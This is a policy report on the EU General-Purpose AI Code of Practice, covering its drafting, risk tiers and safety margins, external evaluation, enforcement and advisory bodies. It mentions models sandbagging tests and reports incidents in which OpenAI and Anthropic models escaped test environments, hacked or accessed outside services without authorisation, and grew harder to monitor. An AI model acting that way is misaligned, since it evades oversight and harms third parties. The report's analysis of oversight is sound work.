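| Provision | First draft | Second draft | Third draft | Final code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large-scale discrimination | On the list of systemic risks | On the list | Off the list; for "potential consideration" | Off the list, but providers must consider risks to fundamental rights when they look for further systemic risks |
| External evaluators before release | "Sufficient" independent testing | Only if the model may add new risk or the provider lacks expertise | Required, unless the model is comparably safe | Required, unless the model is comparably safe or a search for evaluators fails |
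| Copyright in datasets from third parties | Due diligence | Assurances from the supplier, or checks of samples | Reasonable efforts to find out how the supplier collected the data | No measure |

### Fundamental rights and the list of systemic risks

According to DLA Piper's *EU AI Office publishes a first draft of the General-Purpose AI Code*, the first draft listed large-scale discrimination as a systemic risk. The second draft did too, and it also required signatories to consider other risks, such as invasions of privacy and the spread of child sexual abuse material. The third draft kept only four risks on the main list: cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and loss of control over a model. It moved discrimination to a second list and changed that list's title from risks "for consideration" to risks "for potential consideration".

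Google and Microsoft had asked governments, in identical wording, for this change to how the code treats discrimination. The result matches their documented request, but it is an inference that the request led to the change, because the chairs gave other reasons. In the draft the European Commission published, the chairs said they had focused the list on risks specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models. They considered some of the other risks serious but thought the Act's rules for AI systems, or laws on data protection and online platforms, dealt with them better.

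In a separate explainer, the chairs gave the further reason that they wanted to make compliance "as easy as possible" by using a safety framework like those many companies already had. If so, companies influenced the list without having to lobby for it, since they had written those frameworks. Civil society groups quoted the explainer in an open letter, CDT's *Civil society's urgent warning* (2025), and replied that only one of the frameworks the chairs cited seriously addressed human rights and child sexual abuse material, and that Meta's and Google's left out discrimination.

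The legal dispute is about how the Act defines systemic risk. The definition ties this risk to high-impact capabilities but also names fundamental rights among the things it can harm. The chairs had a reasonable argument for taking discrimination off the fixed list, because small and simple models also produce discriminatory results. The groups argued that the Act also covers models with an equivalent impact, whatever their capabilities, and that bias can arise when a provider trains the model. A provider that finds this bias can correct it once, before thousands of companies build products on the model.

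ANSA's *Draft code on AI models biased in favor of Big Tech* (2025) reported that members of the European Parliament who had negotiated the Act wrote to Virkkunen in March 2025. They complained that assessing various risks to fundamental rights and democracy was "now suddenly entirely voluntary", and asked her to reject the code if necessary. Their complaint slightly overstated the change, since manipulation that threatens elections could still fall under the main list. But the third draft left most of the choice to the provider for discrimination and privacy.

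The final text partly reversed the change in the third draft. The European Commission's *Safety and Security Chapter* (2025) requires providers to assess the same four risks and look for others, starting from five broad types that include risks to fundamental rights. It lists discrimination as an example to consider, but doesn't require every provider to treat it as a systemic risk. Brando Benifei, one of the Parliament's lead negotiators on the Act, said that he and his colleagues had secured important provisions on fundamental rights, according to IAPP's *European Commission receives final version of general-purpose AI code of practice*. He had an interest in claiming credit, but the change matches the demand in the letter. The evidence that Parliament influenced the final text is therefore about as strong as the evidence that Google and Microsoft influenced the third draft.

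### Independent external evaluators

The Decoder's *EU AI Office proposes external testing for large-scale models in first draft* reported that the first draft called for "sufficient independent expert testing before deployment" by the AI Office and suitable third parties. The second draft required outside assessors only for risks where a provider could not show that its model was no more dangerous than models already on the market, or where it lacked the expertise to assess them itself. If the provider found no qualified assessor after a good-faith search, it could rely on its own tests.

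The *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* documents company influence on the rules for external assessment. The chairs wrote that providers had objected to strict requirements because there were still few qualified assessors. Providers also found the requirements unnecessary and onerous, and feared they would become a form of advance approval. Other participants wanted stricter rules than those in the first draft. The chairs explained that they had specified when a provider needed an external assessment and had made clear that it could disagree with the assessors' recommendations.

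The third draft, by contrast, required external assessment of all the systemic risks a provider had identified, unless the provider could show that its model was similarly safe to one already on the market or safely derived from one. The Ada Lovelace Institute found the draft otherwise considerably diluted, but welcomed that providers could less easily exempt themselves. The chairs also made concessions, delaying the duty until November 2025 and letting providers turn down assessors who would not protect trade secrets.

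Soder and Oueslati (2025), in *Trust is Good, Assurance is Better*, called external assessment arguably the most contentious measure in the process and described "mounting opposition from industry representatives". They proposed exempting providers only if a four-week search produced no qualified assessor. The final code exempts providers whose search fails, and its example of a search is a public call lasting 20 business days, or four weeks. The third draft had required only two weeks. The chairs may have taken the longer period from this proposal, although they never said so. They did not accept its main point, that a failed search should be the only ground for exemption, because a model that is similarly safe to an existing one remains exempt.

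Companies therefore weakened this provision in the second draft, but they did not get the voluntary rule that some participants had wanted. Civil society's loss on the risk list also limited what external evaluators test. They examine the systemic risks the provider has identified, so a provider that doesn't classify discrimination as a systemic risk need not have anyone else test for it.

### Copyright in other people's datasets

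Many providers train models partly on datasets that others compiled. The second draft would have required them to seek assurances that a private dataset complied with EU copyright law, and to check whether those assurances were plausible. Without sufficient assurances, they would have had to examine a description of the dataset and random samples from it. Google and Microsoft objected that the copyright measures would "reverse the burden of proof".

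In the third draft, providers only had to make reasonable efforts to find out whether the software that collected the data had obeyed robots.txt, a file that website owners can use to tell such software to stay away. They could do this by checking the supplier's website. Bertuzzi (2025) wrote in *AI copyright measures further diluted in EU code of practice* that the change removed the duty to verify copyright compliance. News agencies complained through their European alliance, EANA, that the chairs had significantly weakened the measure.

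The companies asked for a weaker duty, and the final code dropped it. The chair had cited criticism from every category of stakeholder, but the groups objected for opposite reasons. Rights holders wanted a stronger check, so their criticism gave little reason to remove it. The chairs may have concluded that no version would satisfy both sides, but dropping the duty suited the companies better than it suited the rights holders.

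Another copyright change shows why a company's success does not prove its influence. Google and Microsoft also opposed a duty to "ensure lawful access" to protected works. The third draft replaced most of it with a narrower promise not to get around technical barriers such as paywalls. But COMMUNIA had also opposed the duty, on behalf of users, and its *Is Web Scraping the Only Copyright Concern for AI* (2025) called the replacement "a significant improvement". Bruegel (2025), an economic think tank, still found the third draft unnecessarily restrictive on copyright.

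### Other gains and losses

The chairs acknowledged company influence most clearly when explaining why they dropped a less prominent measure from the third draft. The second draft would have had providers regularly assess whether they were following their own safety frameworks. The chairs removed these checks because "many stakeholders, in particular providers" feared too much paperwork for too little benefit.

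Public disclosure requirements also became weaker. The second draft required signatories to publish a summary of their copyright policy, but the third only encouraged them to, as COMMUNIA noted. The third draft also limited the publication of safety frameworks and model reports to cases where it was necessary to assess or reduce risk. The chairs said this second change fit the Act more closely. Companies benefited from both changes, but nothing published shows that they asked for either.

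Other changes added to companies' duties. The third draft required providers to keep records of serious incidents for 36 months instead of 12, because participants had found 12 months too short. That draft had required only reasonable efforts to reduce the risk of a model producing infringing copies of its training material, but the final code requires technical safeguards to prevent it. Meta refused to sign the code and xAI rejected the copyright chapter, so the text was evidently stricter than some companies would accept.

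### Was the extra access justified?

Providers know things about their models that outsiders cannot easily find out. Under the second draft, for example, providers were expected to compare a model's risks with and without its safety measures. The chairs received feedback that providers cannot always remove a measure for such a test, because some are built into the model during training. They therefore required the comparison only where appropriate. The chairs did not name the source of the feedback, but developers are best placed to make this kind of correction.

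Providers' expertise is a good reason to hold technical workshops with them, but it doesn't cover every subject they discussed there. A company may know best how to test a model for bias, but it has no special knowledge of whether discrimination should count as a systemic risk. An equality body or a trade union has at least as much to contribute on that question.

Companies had another kind of influence because the code needed their signatures. An anonymous civil society representative told Corporate Europe Observatory that the code would be "a joke" if the companies did not sign it. The open letter's signatories feared that the chairs were under "huge pressure" to secure as many signatures as possible. Nemitz and Oueslati thought the Commission had more leverage than it was using, because companies that refuse to sign must still obey the Act and would find it harder to prove that they do.

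Both points are partly right. If no large provider had signed the code, it would have had little practical use in the first year, when the Commission could not yet impose fines. But making a concession to a company that threatens to stay out only makes sense if it is likely to change the company's mind, and Meta had announced its refusal before the third draft appeared. The chairs had more reason to listen to companies that raised specific problems and might still sign.

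The AI Office could have kept the provider workshops and still made the process fairer. It could have sent out the minutes it promised and held the civil society workshop in the first round, before the chairs had settled the list of risks. The chairs could also have named the type of participant behind each major change, as they did for the paperwork objection. Readers would then know whether Google and Microsoft, the Commission or someone else had asked the chairs to move discrimination off the list.

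## Can anyone check whether a company follows the code?

The AI Office can check most of the steps in the code, because companies that sign the code must send it their safety rules and a report on each model. It is much harder to check whether a company was right to accept a risk, because each company sets its own limit. The public depends mainly on what the companies choose to publish.

Compliance is hardest to check for the safety and security chapter, which applies only to models with systemic risk. In July 2025 CSET, a technology policy centre at Georgetown University, called this chapter the clearest account so far of how the EU expects developers to test and secure their most advanced models.

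### From framework to incident report

Samwald and colleagues set out the following procedure in the chapter:

1. The company writes a framework that explains how it assesses and reduces systemic risks, what limits it uses and who is responsible. It confirms the framework at least two weeks before it releases a model and gives the AI Office an unredacted copy within five business days. At least once a year, it reviews the framework and records any cases in which it did not follow it.
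2. It identifies the model's systemic risks, including the four that every signatory must assess, and writes scenarios of how each could lead to harm.
3. It analyses each risk by testing the model, gathering other information and estimating how likely and how severe the harm would be. The estimate can be a number or a word such as "moderate".
4. It compares the results with its own criteria and decides whether the risks are acceptable.
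5. If they are not, it adds safeguards or restricts the model, and then repeats the assessment. Safeguards can include filtering the model's answers and protecting the model against theft.
6. It sends the AI Office a model report by the time it releases the model. The report explains why the company considers the risks acceptable and what would change its mind. It also contains the relevant test results, with at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each test.
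7. It reports serious incidents. The first report is due within two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and 15 for other serious harm. The final report is due within 60 days of the company resolving the incident.

The AI Office can easily see whether a report is late or leaves out a compulsory risk. It can also use the random samples to check whether the company scored the answers sensibly, and it can ask for more samples. But the Office does not approve the model before release. It may receive the full report up to 15 business days after release if it considers the company to be acting in good faith and has an interim report.

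### Who decides what the key terms mean

| Term | Meaning in the chapter | Who gives it a value |
|---|---|---|
| "Appropriate" | Suitable and necessary for assessing or reducing systemic risk | The company first, though the AI Office can disagree |
| "Best practice" | The methods that providers of such models accept as the best | The providers together |
| "State of the art" | The forefront of research, governance and technology, beyond best practice | Nobody in particular |
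| Risk tier | A measurable level of risk, defined at least partly by what the model can do | The company, in its framework |
| Safety margin | An allowance for faulty tests, failing safeguards and later improvements in the model | The company |

The definition of "best practice" depends on what companies accept, so they could lower the standard together. The chapter often avoids this by requiring the "state of the art" instead, for example in model tests, but it doesn't explain how to settle a dispute about what that is. A company must be able to justify its choice of method if the AI Office asks, so the Office at least has an argument to examine.

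Companies also discuss such questions with the AI Office in the Signatory Taskforce, which the Office chairs. According to the European Commission, the taskforce is meant to make signatories apply the code coherently. A shared interpretation is fairer than 20 separate ones, but it also means that companies help define the terms by which the Office will judge them.

The chapter can be precise where its drafters had a clear picture of the threat. A company must protect its unreleased models against attackers including teams comparable to ten experienced professionals who spend several months and up to €1 million on the operation. A security firm could test that protection by assembling such a team and trying to break in. The chapter sets no comparably specific standard for the risk tiers. They must be "measurable", and at least one must lie above the model's current level, but the company chooses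 the test and the score.

### A model close to the line

Suppose a company tests a model on 40 hazardous tasks. A model that could pass at least 50% of all such tasks would reach the company's risk tier and need stronger safeguards. This model passes 18 of the 40, or 45%, so it seems to be below the tier.

The test is too small to show this. If the 40 tasks are like a random sample of all the tasks that matter, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 30% to 60%, so the model's true success rate could easily be above or below 50%. With a score of 45%, the company would need about 400 tasks to bring the whole interval below 50%, and specialists may need a long time to write that many realistic tasks. The chapter mentions "large enough sample sizes" as one sign of a sound test but gives no number.

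The test may also have understated the model's ability. The company might have used poor prompts or withheld tools that a criminal would have, or the model might have recognised the test and deliberately done badly. The chapter therefore requires companies to match the skills of the people who might misuse the model. If better prompts helped the model to pass four of the 22 tasks it had failed, its score would rise to 55%. Using 400 tasks with the same poor prompts would give a more precise score, but it would still be too low.

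A safety margin deals with both kinds of uncertainty by lowering the score at which the company acts:

| Rule | Highest score that counts as below the tier |
|---|---|
| No margin | 19 of 40 |
| Margin for chance | 13 of 40 |
| Margin for chance, and for prompts that may have cost the model four tasks | 9 of 40 |

With either margin, the company has to treat a model that passed 18 tasks as if it had reached the tier. It may still release the model, but only with the safeguards that make the risk acceptable under its framework.

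Margins also cause false alarms. A model with a true success rate of 40% is well below the tier, yet it would score 13 or less in only about one test in five. A strict margin gives the company a reason to test more thoroughly, because writing more tasks reduces false alarms.

A company that used no margin would clearly break the code. But if one company chose a margin of two percentage points and another chose 20, both could call their margins "appropriate". The AI Office can check the calculation behind each margin and ask for a better one. Whether 50% was the right place for the tier is a separate question, which depends on how much a model that passes half the tasks would help an attacker.

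### What outside evaluators can see

For each systemic risk, both the company's own staff and independent external evaluators must test the model. Evaluators may not depend on the company financially or operationally, and they must reach their conclusions free from its control. The chapter does not specify how much of an evaluator's income may come from the company whose model it tests. This could matter in a small market where a few large companies are the main customers.

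A company must give evaluators enough access to do the job properly:

- They should be able to test the version with the fewest safeguards, if there is one, because it shows what the model could do if someone got around its protections.
- They should see the model's written reasoning and, where appropriate, technical data from inside the model.
- They need enough time and computing power. The chapter considers at least 20 business days appropriate for most tests.
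- The company may not store or analyse the evaluators' inputs and the model's answers without permission.

The last rule stops a company from learning the test and training its next model to pass it. If the evaluators write a report, the company includes it in the model report, as far as confidentiality allows. The AI Office can then compare the evaluators' assessment of the model with the company's own.

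The exemption for models that are similarly safe to an existing one applies only if the new model scores no higher than the older one on relevant benchmarks, apart from negligible or minor differences that do not materially raise the risk. A company's most capable new model will therefore rarely qualify, though a smaller or cheaper version of an existing model might.

The older model used for comparison is the weak point, because it may never have gone through the code's full risk assessment if it was on the market before the code's publication in July 2025. For such a model, the company only needs to know it well and have no reasonable grounds to think its risks are unacceptable.

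A company that searches for evaluators and finds none must account for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable. In the example, it could do so by lowering the limit below nine tasks. It must also explain to the AI Office why the exemption applies.

After releasing a model, the company must give "an adequate number" of independent evaluators free access to the most capable version on the market and to that same version with the fewest safeguards. Models that are similarly safe to an existing one are exempt. The company may not take legal or technical action against evaluators who follow certain rules, and it normally cannot delay publication of their findings by more than 30 business days. These evaluations are the public's best chance of learning whether the company's own assessment was sound. But the company selects the evaluators, using criteria it must publish,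 and decides how many are adequate.

### Who is responsible inside the company?

Even the more specific passages can need interpretation. Commitment 8 requires a company to divide four responsibilities for systemic risk among its managers and governing bodies. The chapter offers a model division, and the code presumes that a company following it, as appropriate for its risks, has done enough:

| Responsibility | Who holds it in the model division |
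|---|---|
| Oversight | A board committee, such as the risk committee, or another independent body |
| Ownership | The executives who run research or products |
| Support and monitoring | A different executive, such as a chief risk officer, who does not run those activities |
| Assurance | A head of internal audit or someone similar, with an audit team |

A company can also choose a different division that suits its structure. The AI Office then has to judge, for example, whether a laboratory without an internal audit team has found a good enough substitute.

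The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) is entirely about how companies should interpret Commitment 8. The EU's publications catalogue lists the Commission's digital department as the author and names no individuals. The report focuses on the division of responsibilities because "the need for clarification is greatest here". It analyses the text's wording, context and purpose, much as a court would with a law, and considers whether each reading is proportionate and gives the rule practical effect. It also compares the code with practice in other safety-critical industries and includes a detailed checklist.

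The report appeared on 28 October 2026, more than 15 months after the code and almost three months after enforcement began. It cannot change the code, but a company would be unwise to ignore it, because the AI Office belongs to the same department.

A checklist makes it easy to verify that the chief risk officer does not also run research, but it is less useful for finding out whether that officer could stop a launch the head of research wanted. To address this, the chapter requires adequate resources and a "healthy risk culture", and it suggests anonymous staff surveys as one indicator. The AI Office would learn more from these surveys than from an organisation chart, but the chapter does not make them compulsory.

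### When the code and the Act differ

A company could also follow the code and still break the law. The AI Act requires providers to keep up-to-date information on the energy their models use, including during development, but the code appears to excuse them in some circumstances. Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *EU lawmaker files complaint over AI Act's energy disclosure application* that Sergey Lagodinsky, a member of the European Parliament, had complained to the European Ombudsman that the exemption for missing energy data broke the Act and made the duty unenforceable.

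Lagodinsky had first asked the Commission to bring the code into line with the Act. The Commission replied that it could only decide whether the code as a whole was adequate. The Ombudsman opened case 3162/2025/MIK on 19 February 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Ombudswoman opened inquiry into possible discrepancies*. According to the European Ombudsman's *Ombudswoman asks Commission for clarity on guidelines assisting AI Act implementation*, she asked the Commission to respond to the concerns about energy data and to clarify why it thought it could not assess individual parts of the code. She also asked how it would decide whether to approve the code through an implementing act, as Lagodinsky had suggested.

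The Brussels Times' *Complaints to EU Ombudsman surge as AI chatbots reshape watchdog's role* reported that the inquiry was still open that spring. In July the Omnibus removed the Commission's power to approve a code by implementing act, which removed most of that question's practical importance.

The Commission has to assess whether the code covers the duties in the Act. It reasonably argues that it should not rewrite a text by independent experts, but it can assess a measure without rewriting it. It also cleared every draft before publication, so it had several chances to raise the problem with the chairs.

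The result is uncertain for a company that uses the exemption. The AI Office could still demand the energy data under the Act, but it would then have to explain why the company should not have relied on a code that the Commission had found adequate.

### What the companies' own documents show

Researchers cannot normally read the full model reports, so they study the frameworks and other documents that companies publish. *Mapping Industry Practices to the EU AI Act's GPAI Code of Practice* (Stelling, Yang and colleagues, 2025) compares such documents with the safety measures in the code's third draft. For most measures, it found a precedent in the documents of at least five companies. These precedents weaken the complaint that the code demanded things no company was doing. The paper also states that they do not show compliance, because a company can describe a practice in a policy without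 carrying it out.

A second study, *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, December 2025), scored the frameworks of 12 companies on 65 criteria. The scores were low, and many commitments were too vague for anyone to check whether the company had kept them. For instance, if a framework promises "strong safeguards" above a certain tier, the AI Office cannot tell which safeguards are missing.

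The researchers all worked at SaferAI and drew on practice in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. They acknowledged that low scores might be natural in such a young field. They did not score against the code, so a low score does not mean that a company broke it. The finding about vagueness is still relevant, because the code makes each company's framework the main standard for judging that company.

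The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) found that outsiders had done little to assess whether companies follow their frameworks. Most frameworks were recent, public information was scarce, and there were no standardised external audits. The report also cites a study which found that AI companies had kept some of their earlier voluntary promises much better than others. The code's signatories have a stronger incentive to keep their promises, because the AI Office can now fine them for breaking the underlying law.

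### Enforcement since August 2026

The AI Office's enforcement powers took effect on 2 August 2026. It can evaluate models, restrict access to them and fine providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). Its evaluation unit had 36 staff shortly before the powers took effect (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). That is a small team to review detailed reports from several of the world's largest companies and test their models.

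On 24 August the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information. Boursorama's *IA : après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations* (2026) reported that dozens of companies received them. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* described questions on cybersecurity, safety and copyright. Providers of models with systemic risk received additional questions about their duties under Article 55, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Mätzler's firm represents AI providers and had found the Office's approach very cooperative before the requests.

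The requests followed several incidents in which AI models broke out of tests. An OpenAI agent had escaped its test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, and an Anthropic model had gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported in October that the EU was investigating both companies. According to Constantin's account of that report in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026), both had handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office considered the documents insufficient and sent formal requests.

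The clearest known failure followed another incident, in May 2026, when OpenAI models escaped a test and interacted with RubyGems, a service that distributes software. Soares (2026) writes in *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* that the Commission acknowledged OpenAI had not submitted the report the Act requires. The code allows five days for a first report on a serious cybersecurity breach, so a missed deadline is easy to prove once the incident is known. It is harder to find out about an incident that a company keeps to itself. The AI Office has since launched tools for complaints and whistleblowers, which should help.

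Lawyers disagree about whether the Act covers a model that is still in testing. The Commission told Soares that a provider's duties apply from the start of the model's large pre-training run until its retirement. Gianmarco Gori, a legal researcher at Vrije Universiteit Brussel, replied that the Act is product legislation, centred on placing products on the market, and that there is no clear consensus on unreleased models. According to Constantin, some lawyers think the Act's research exemption covers testing.

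Signatories to the code agree to manage systemic risks during development as well as after release, and to continue development only if the risks are acceptable. OpenAI and Anthropic both signed it, so they can hardly argue that they never expected to control a model in testing. But the AI Office can fine companies only for breaching the Act, not the code. It also normally receives the model report only at release, so it may know little about an unreleased model unless it asks.

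Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said in September that the Commission could restrict, withdraw or even recall models in extreme cases (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). Harshvardhan Pandit of Trinity College Dublin pointed out to Soares that a provider could respond by switching to another model. He suggested checking whether companies do what they promised in the code, such as reassessing risks after a serious incident. This would be a good use of a small team, because the code already specifies which documents a company should have.

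### Flexible outcomes or fixed thresholds?

The code's drafters chose flexibility because AI changes quickly. Signatories agree to interpret the chapter according to its purpose, and a company may use a new method that achieves the same or better safety more efficiently. A fixed score on a named test could soon become useless, because test questions can leak into training data and companies can train a model to pass one test without making it safer.

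When two companies set different limits, the stricter one is at a disadvantage. Suppose one puts its tier at 50% and another puts it at 80% on very similar tasks. A model that scores 65% needs stronger safeguards at the first company but not at the second, although both are following their own frameworks. The first company may then be tempted to raise its tier to avoid a burden its competitor doesn't have.

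According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, aviation and nuclear power use explicit numerical limits for risk, but AI companies' frameworks typically do not. The comparison is imperfect because those industries have decades of data on failures, while nobody has similar data on attacks with AI-designed weapons. This makes it hard to know how well a test score predicts real harm.

This uncertainty is a good reason not to write one permanent number into the code, but it does little to justify leaving the number to the companies, whose own tiers rest on the same weak evidence. If anything, it supports wider safety margins for everyone.

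The AI Office could start by standardising how companies test their models. It could expect them to set each tier before running the test, and to report the number of tasks, the confidence interval and the methods used to draw out the model's abilities. Companies already have to explain any change to their framework, so the Office can see whether a company raised a tier after a worrying result. The Office also receives every signatory's unredacted framework and can ask the company with the 80% tier to justify the difference.

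Common minimum tiers for the four compulsory risks would be a sensible next step once evaluators can reproduce each other's results. Until then, the Office can still challenge a tier that is far too lenient.

### A harmonised standard is years away

A harmonised standard for general-purpose models could settle some of these questions, but the Commission had not requested one by October 2026. Even if CEN and CENELEC began one in early 2027 and worked as fast as they did on EN 18286, it would not be ready before late 2028.

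JTC 21 could not copy the code unchanged, because a safety margin that only has to be "appropriate" would be unlikely to pass the Commission's checklist for harmonised standards. The rules on protecting models against theft would be easier to convert, because many already name a specific measure, such as encrypting stored models or checking every six months who has access to them. The code's requirements for rigorous tests could also become a standard if experts agreed on sample sizes and on how to draw out a model's abilities.

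The risk tiers would be the hardest part. The committee could leave them to each company, as its draft on risk management does for high-risk systems, but then companies would get a presumption of conformity for limits they had chosen themselves. If it set common tiers, it would need people who know how to test the most advanced models, many of whom work for the companies that build them.

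## What do outside experts do once the texts are in force?

Once a standard or code is in force, outside experts mostly advise the AI Office and build tests for it, and the Office decides whether to act on their work. Most of these roles are new. The European Commission's *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support* (2026) announced the members of two advisory bodies, the scientific panel and the Advisory Forum, on 1 June 2026, ten months after the duties for general-purpose models began.

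### The scientific panel

The scientific panel advises mainly on general-purpose models. Article 68 of the Act provides for the panel, and *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025) sets its rules. The regulation caps the panel at 60 members, and the European Commission (2025) chose that maximum in its call for applicants. At least four-fifths of members must come from EEA countries, and each of these countries should have one to three nationals on the panel if suitable people apply.

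The call closed on 14 September 2025, so the European Commission took more than eight months to choose the 60 members. Its list includes at least one member from every EEA country except Liechtenstein. Eleven members come from outside the EEA, one fewer than the rules allow. Most members are academics. The members nominated Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who works on AI at the University of Cambridge, as chair.

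During their two-year terms, members may not work for an AI provider or have a contract with one that could affect their independence. The ban does not cover past jobs. Members must declare other interests that might compromise them, including relevant circumstances of close relatives, and the Commission publishes the declarations.

Four panel members helped to write the code: Yoshua Bengio, Matthias Samwald, Markus Anderljung and Céline Castets-Renard. They can explain what a disputed passage was meant to achieve, as far as their confidentiality promise allows. But they would be judging their own work if the AI Office asked the panel whether the code's measures were strong enough.

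Another member, the Oxford computer scientist Alessandro Abate, is also the AI Office's Lead Scientific Adviser, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). The rules on outside ties require members to be independent of AI providers but not of the Office. Panel members may not take instructions from anyone in their panel work, which could be awkward for someone who also advises the Office directly.

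### Qualified alerts

The panel's strongest power is to send the AI Office a "qualified alert" about a model. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts* (2026) explains that the panel can do this if it suspects that the model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level. The panel can also send an alert if it thinks a model meets the Act's conditions for systemic risk. Such an alert could lead the Commission to impose the extra duties of Article 55 on a model trained with less computation than the Act's threshold.

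An alert goes through these steps:

1. Members may start preparing an alert on their own initiative.
2. If they need a company's documents, the rapporteur, the member in charge of the task, can ask the AI Office to obtain them. At least a third of the panel, or 20 members, must agree. The Office may refuse but must give reasons.
3. Only the rapporteur and the contributors, normally two, may read the documents.
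4. A majority of the panel, at least 31 members, must vote for the alert.
5. The Office has two weeks to decide whether to use its powers, for example to evaluate the model, or to close the alert. If it asks the panel for more information, the two weeks start only when it has received it.

The third and fourth steps work poorly together. About three people can read the confidential evidence, but 31 have to vote, so most members would have to rely on a summary without trade secrets. The European Commission's regulation also requires the Office to explain why it refused to obtain documents, but not why it closed an alert.

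The pay rules could also discourage alerts. The Commission pays rapporteurs and contributors for tasks the AI Office requests, but the rules provide only for expenses when members start an alert themselves.

The panel had probably not sent any alerts by early December 2026. The Commission's public accounts of the panel's work mention none, though the publication rules do not expressly cover alerts. The panel's clearest contribution so far concerns the incidents in which models escaped from tests. It held a special meeting about them on 9 October and then contributed questions for the AI Office's requests to OpenAI and Anthropic, according to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*. The Office asked both companies about every case in which a model had breached containment, including whether the EU was affected and what they had changed as a result.

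Uuk (2026) writes in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* that the Commission also wanted to know about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor. The panel had discussed that subject at its October meeting. The AI Office was already looking into both companies, so an alert might have added little in this case. An alert would matter more for a risk that the Office had missed or did not want to pursue.

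On 23 November the panel met in person for the first time and discussed the scope of its first projects, which will cover model evaluations, cyberattacks, manipulation and wider social risks, weapons of mass destruction, and loss of control.

### Contractors for safety tests

The panel is larger than the AI Office's 36-person evaluation unit, but its members have other jobs. The Office therefore also pays outside organisations for technical work. In May 2025 MLex's *Contract for systemic risks under AI Act issued by EU Commission* (2025) reported a tender worth €9 million, divided into six lots. Five of them each deal with one kind of systemic risk:

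- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats
- cyberattacks
- loss of control
- harmful manipulation
- socio-technical risks, which arise from how people and institutions use AI

Under the European Union's tender, contractors hold workshops with the AI Office to work out how a model could cause harm. They then write scenarios, propose thresholds and develop tests that only the Commission may use.

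The first lot went to a group led by FAR.AI, an AI safety research non-profit that will also assess the most advanced models, according to *FAR.AI Selected to Lead EU AI Act CBRN Risk Consortium*. SecureBio (2026), which develops the biological tests, named SaferAI, the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) and Nemesys Insights among the other members. SecureBio had already won a US government contract for such tests.

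The thresholds could become the contractors' most important product, because the AI Office could use them to argue that a company has set its own risk tier too leniently. The Office would then be using figures that neither the participants in the code nor the public had discussed.

Keeping the tests private stops companies from training their models to pass them. It also prevents other researchers from checking whether the tests measure the right thing. The Office could publish the method and some retired questions without revealing the current tests. It could also ask panel members with no link to the contractor to review the material that stays private.

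Finding such members may take some care, because few people specialise in this work. Anderljung, a panel member, was at GovAI when he helped write the code, and another member, Adam Gleave, co-founded FAR.AI. SaferAI takes part in JTC 21 and has scored AI companies' safety frameworks. None of this breaks the rule on ties to AI providers. The Commission considers conflicts of interest when it assigns tasks, and can give a task to someone else if a member's evaluation work would affect their impartiality. The implementing regulation does not specify whether a member with such a conflict may vote on an alert, so the panel would need to settle this in its rules of procedure.

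In an open letter that Uuk summarised, The Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain pointed out that the most demanding duties depend on what companies declare about themselves. They asked the EU to build the capacity to verify claims about computing power and test results. The €9 million tender is a start, but it averages only €1.5 million per lot.

Companies also hire their own external evaluators under the code. The AI Office held a workshop on how qualified and independent these evaluators must be, and published a report on the workshop, *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models* (European Commission).

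### The Advisory Forum

Interested groups advise the European Commission and the AI Board on the whole Act, including standards, through the Advisory Forum. The Commission chose the forum's 174 members from more than 700 applications by companies, civil society organisations and academics. Members serve for two years and can renew their term once.

Five bodies have permanent seats on the Advisory Forum: CEN, CENELEC, ETSI, the EU Agency for Fundamental Rights and ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. The Commission must consult the Forum when it prepares a standardisation request or drafts common specifications (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *The Advisory Forum*, 2026). CEN and CENELEC can therefore comment on a request through the Forum before they decide whether to accept it. The Agency for Fundamental Rights, which has no vote in JTC 21, can comment at the same stage.

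The Forum did not exist when the Commission adopted the current request in June 2025. That request expires in February 2027, so a replacement would give the Forum its first real chance to influence the standards.

The European Commission's *Article 67* requires the Advisory Forum's membership to be balanced between commercial and non-commercial interests and, on the commercial side, between small firms and others. Members do not have to be independent of AI companies. ECNL's *Four things to know about the EU AI Act Advisory Forum* (2026) criticised the result because only 36 of the 174 members represent organisations registered as non-profits. ECNL, which defends civil society organisations and has a member on the Forum, counts these 36 as the seats for rights and the public interest.

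The figure is a poor measure of the balance the law requires. Academics may also count as non-commercial, and a trade association can register as a non-profit even though it represents companies. The Commission could settle the question by publishing how it classified each member.

ECNL's complaint about timing is stronger. The selection ended nine months after the call for applicants closed, so the Forum could not advise on the Omnibus or on important guidelines in the first half of 2026. In April, ECNL and more than 35 other organisations and researchers had urged the AI Office to hurry.

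At its second meeting, on 16 November 2026, the Forum adopted its rules of procedure and elected two co-chairs, according to the European Commission's *The AI Act Advisory Forum holds its second meeting*. Laura Lázaro Cabrera of the Center for Democracy and Technology Europe represents the non-commercial members, and Catarina Santos Nunes of Starkdata, a Portuguese AI company, represents the commercial ones. The non-commercial members therefore hold half of the leadership, regardless of how many seats they have.

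Members also discussed AI companions and AI agents as possible subjects for future advice. The Forum prepares opinions at the request of the Commission or the AI Board but, unlike the panel, cannot issue alerts. It must publish an annual report, which should make it easier to see how often the Commission asked for its advice.

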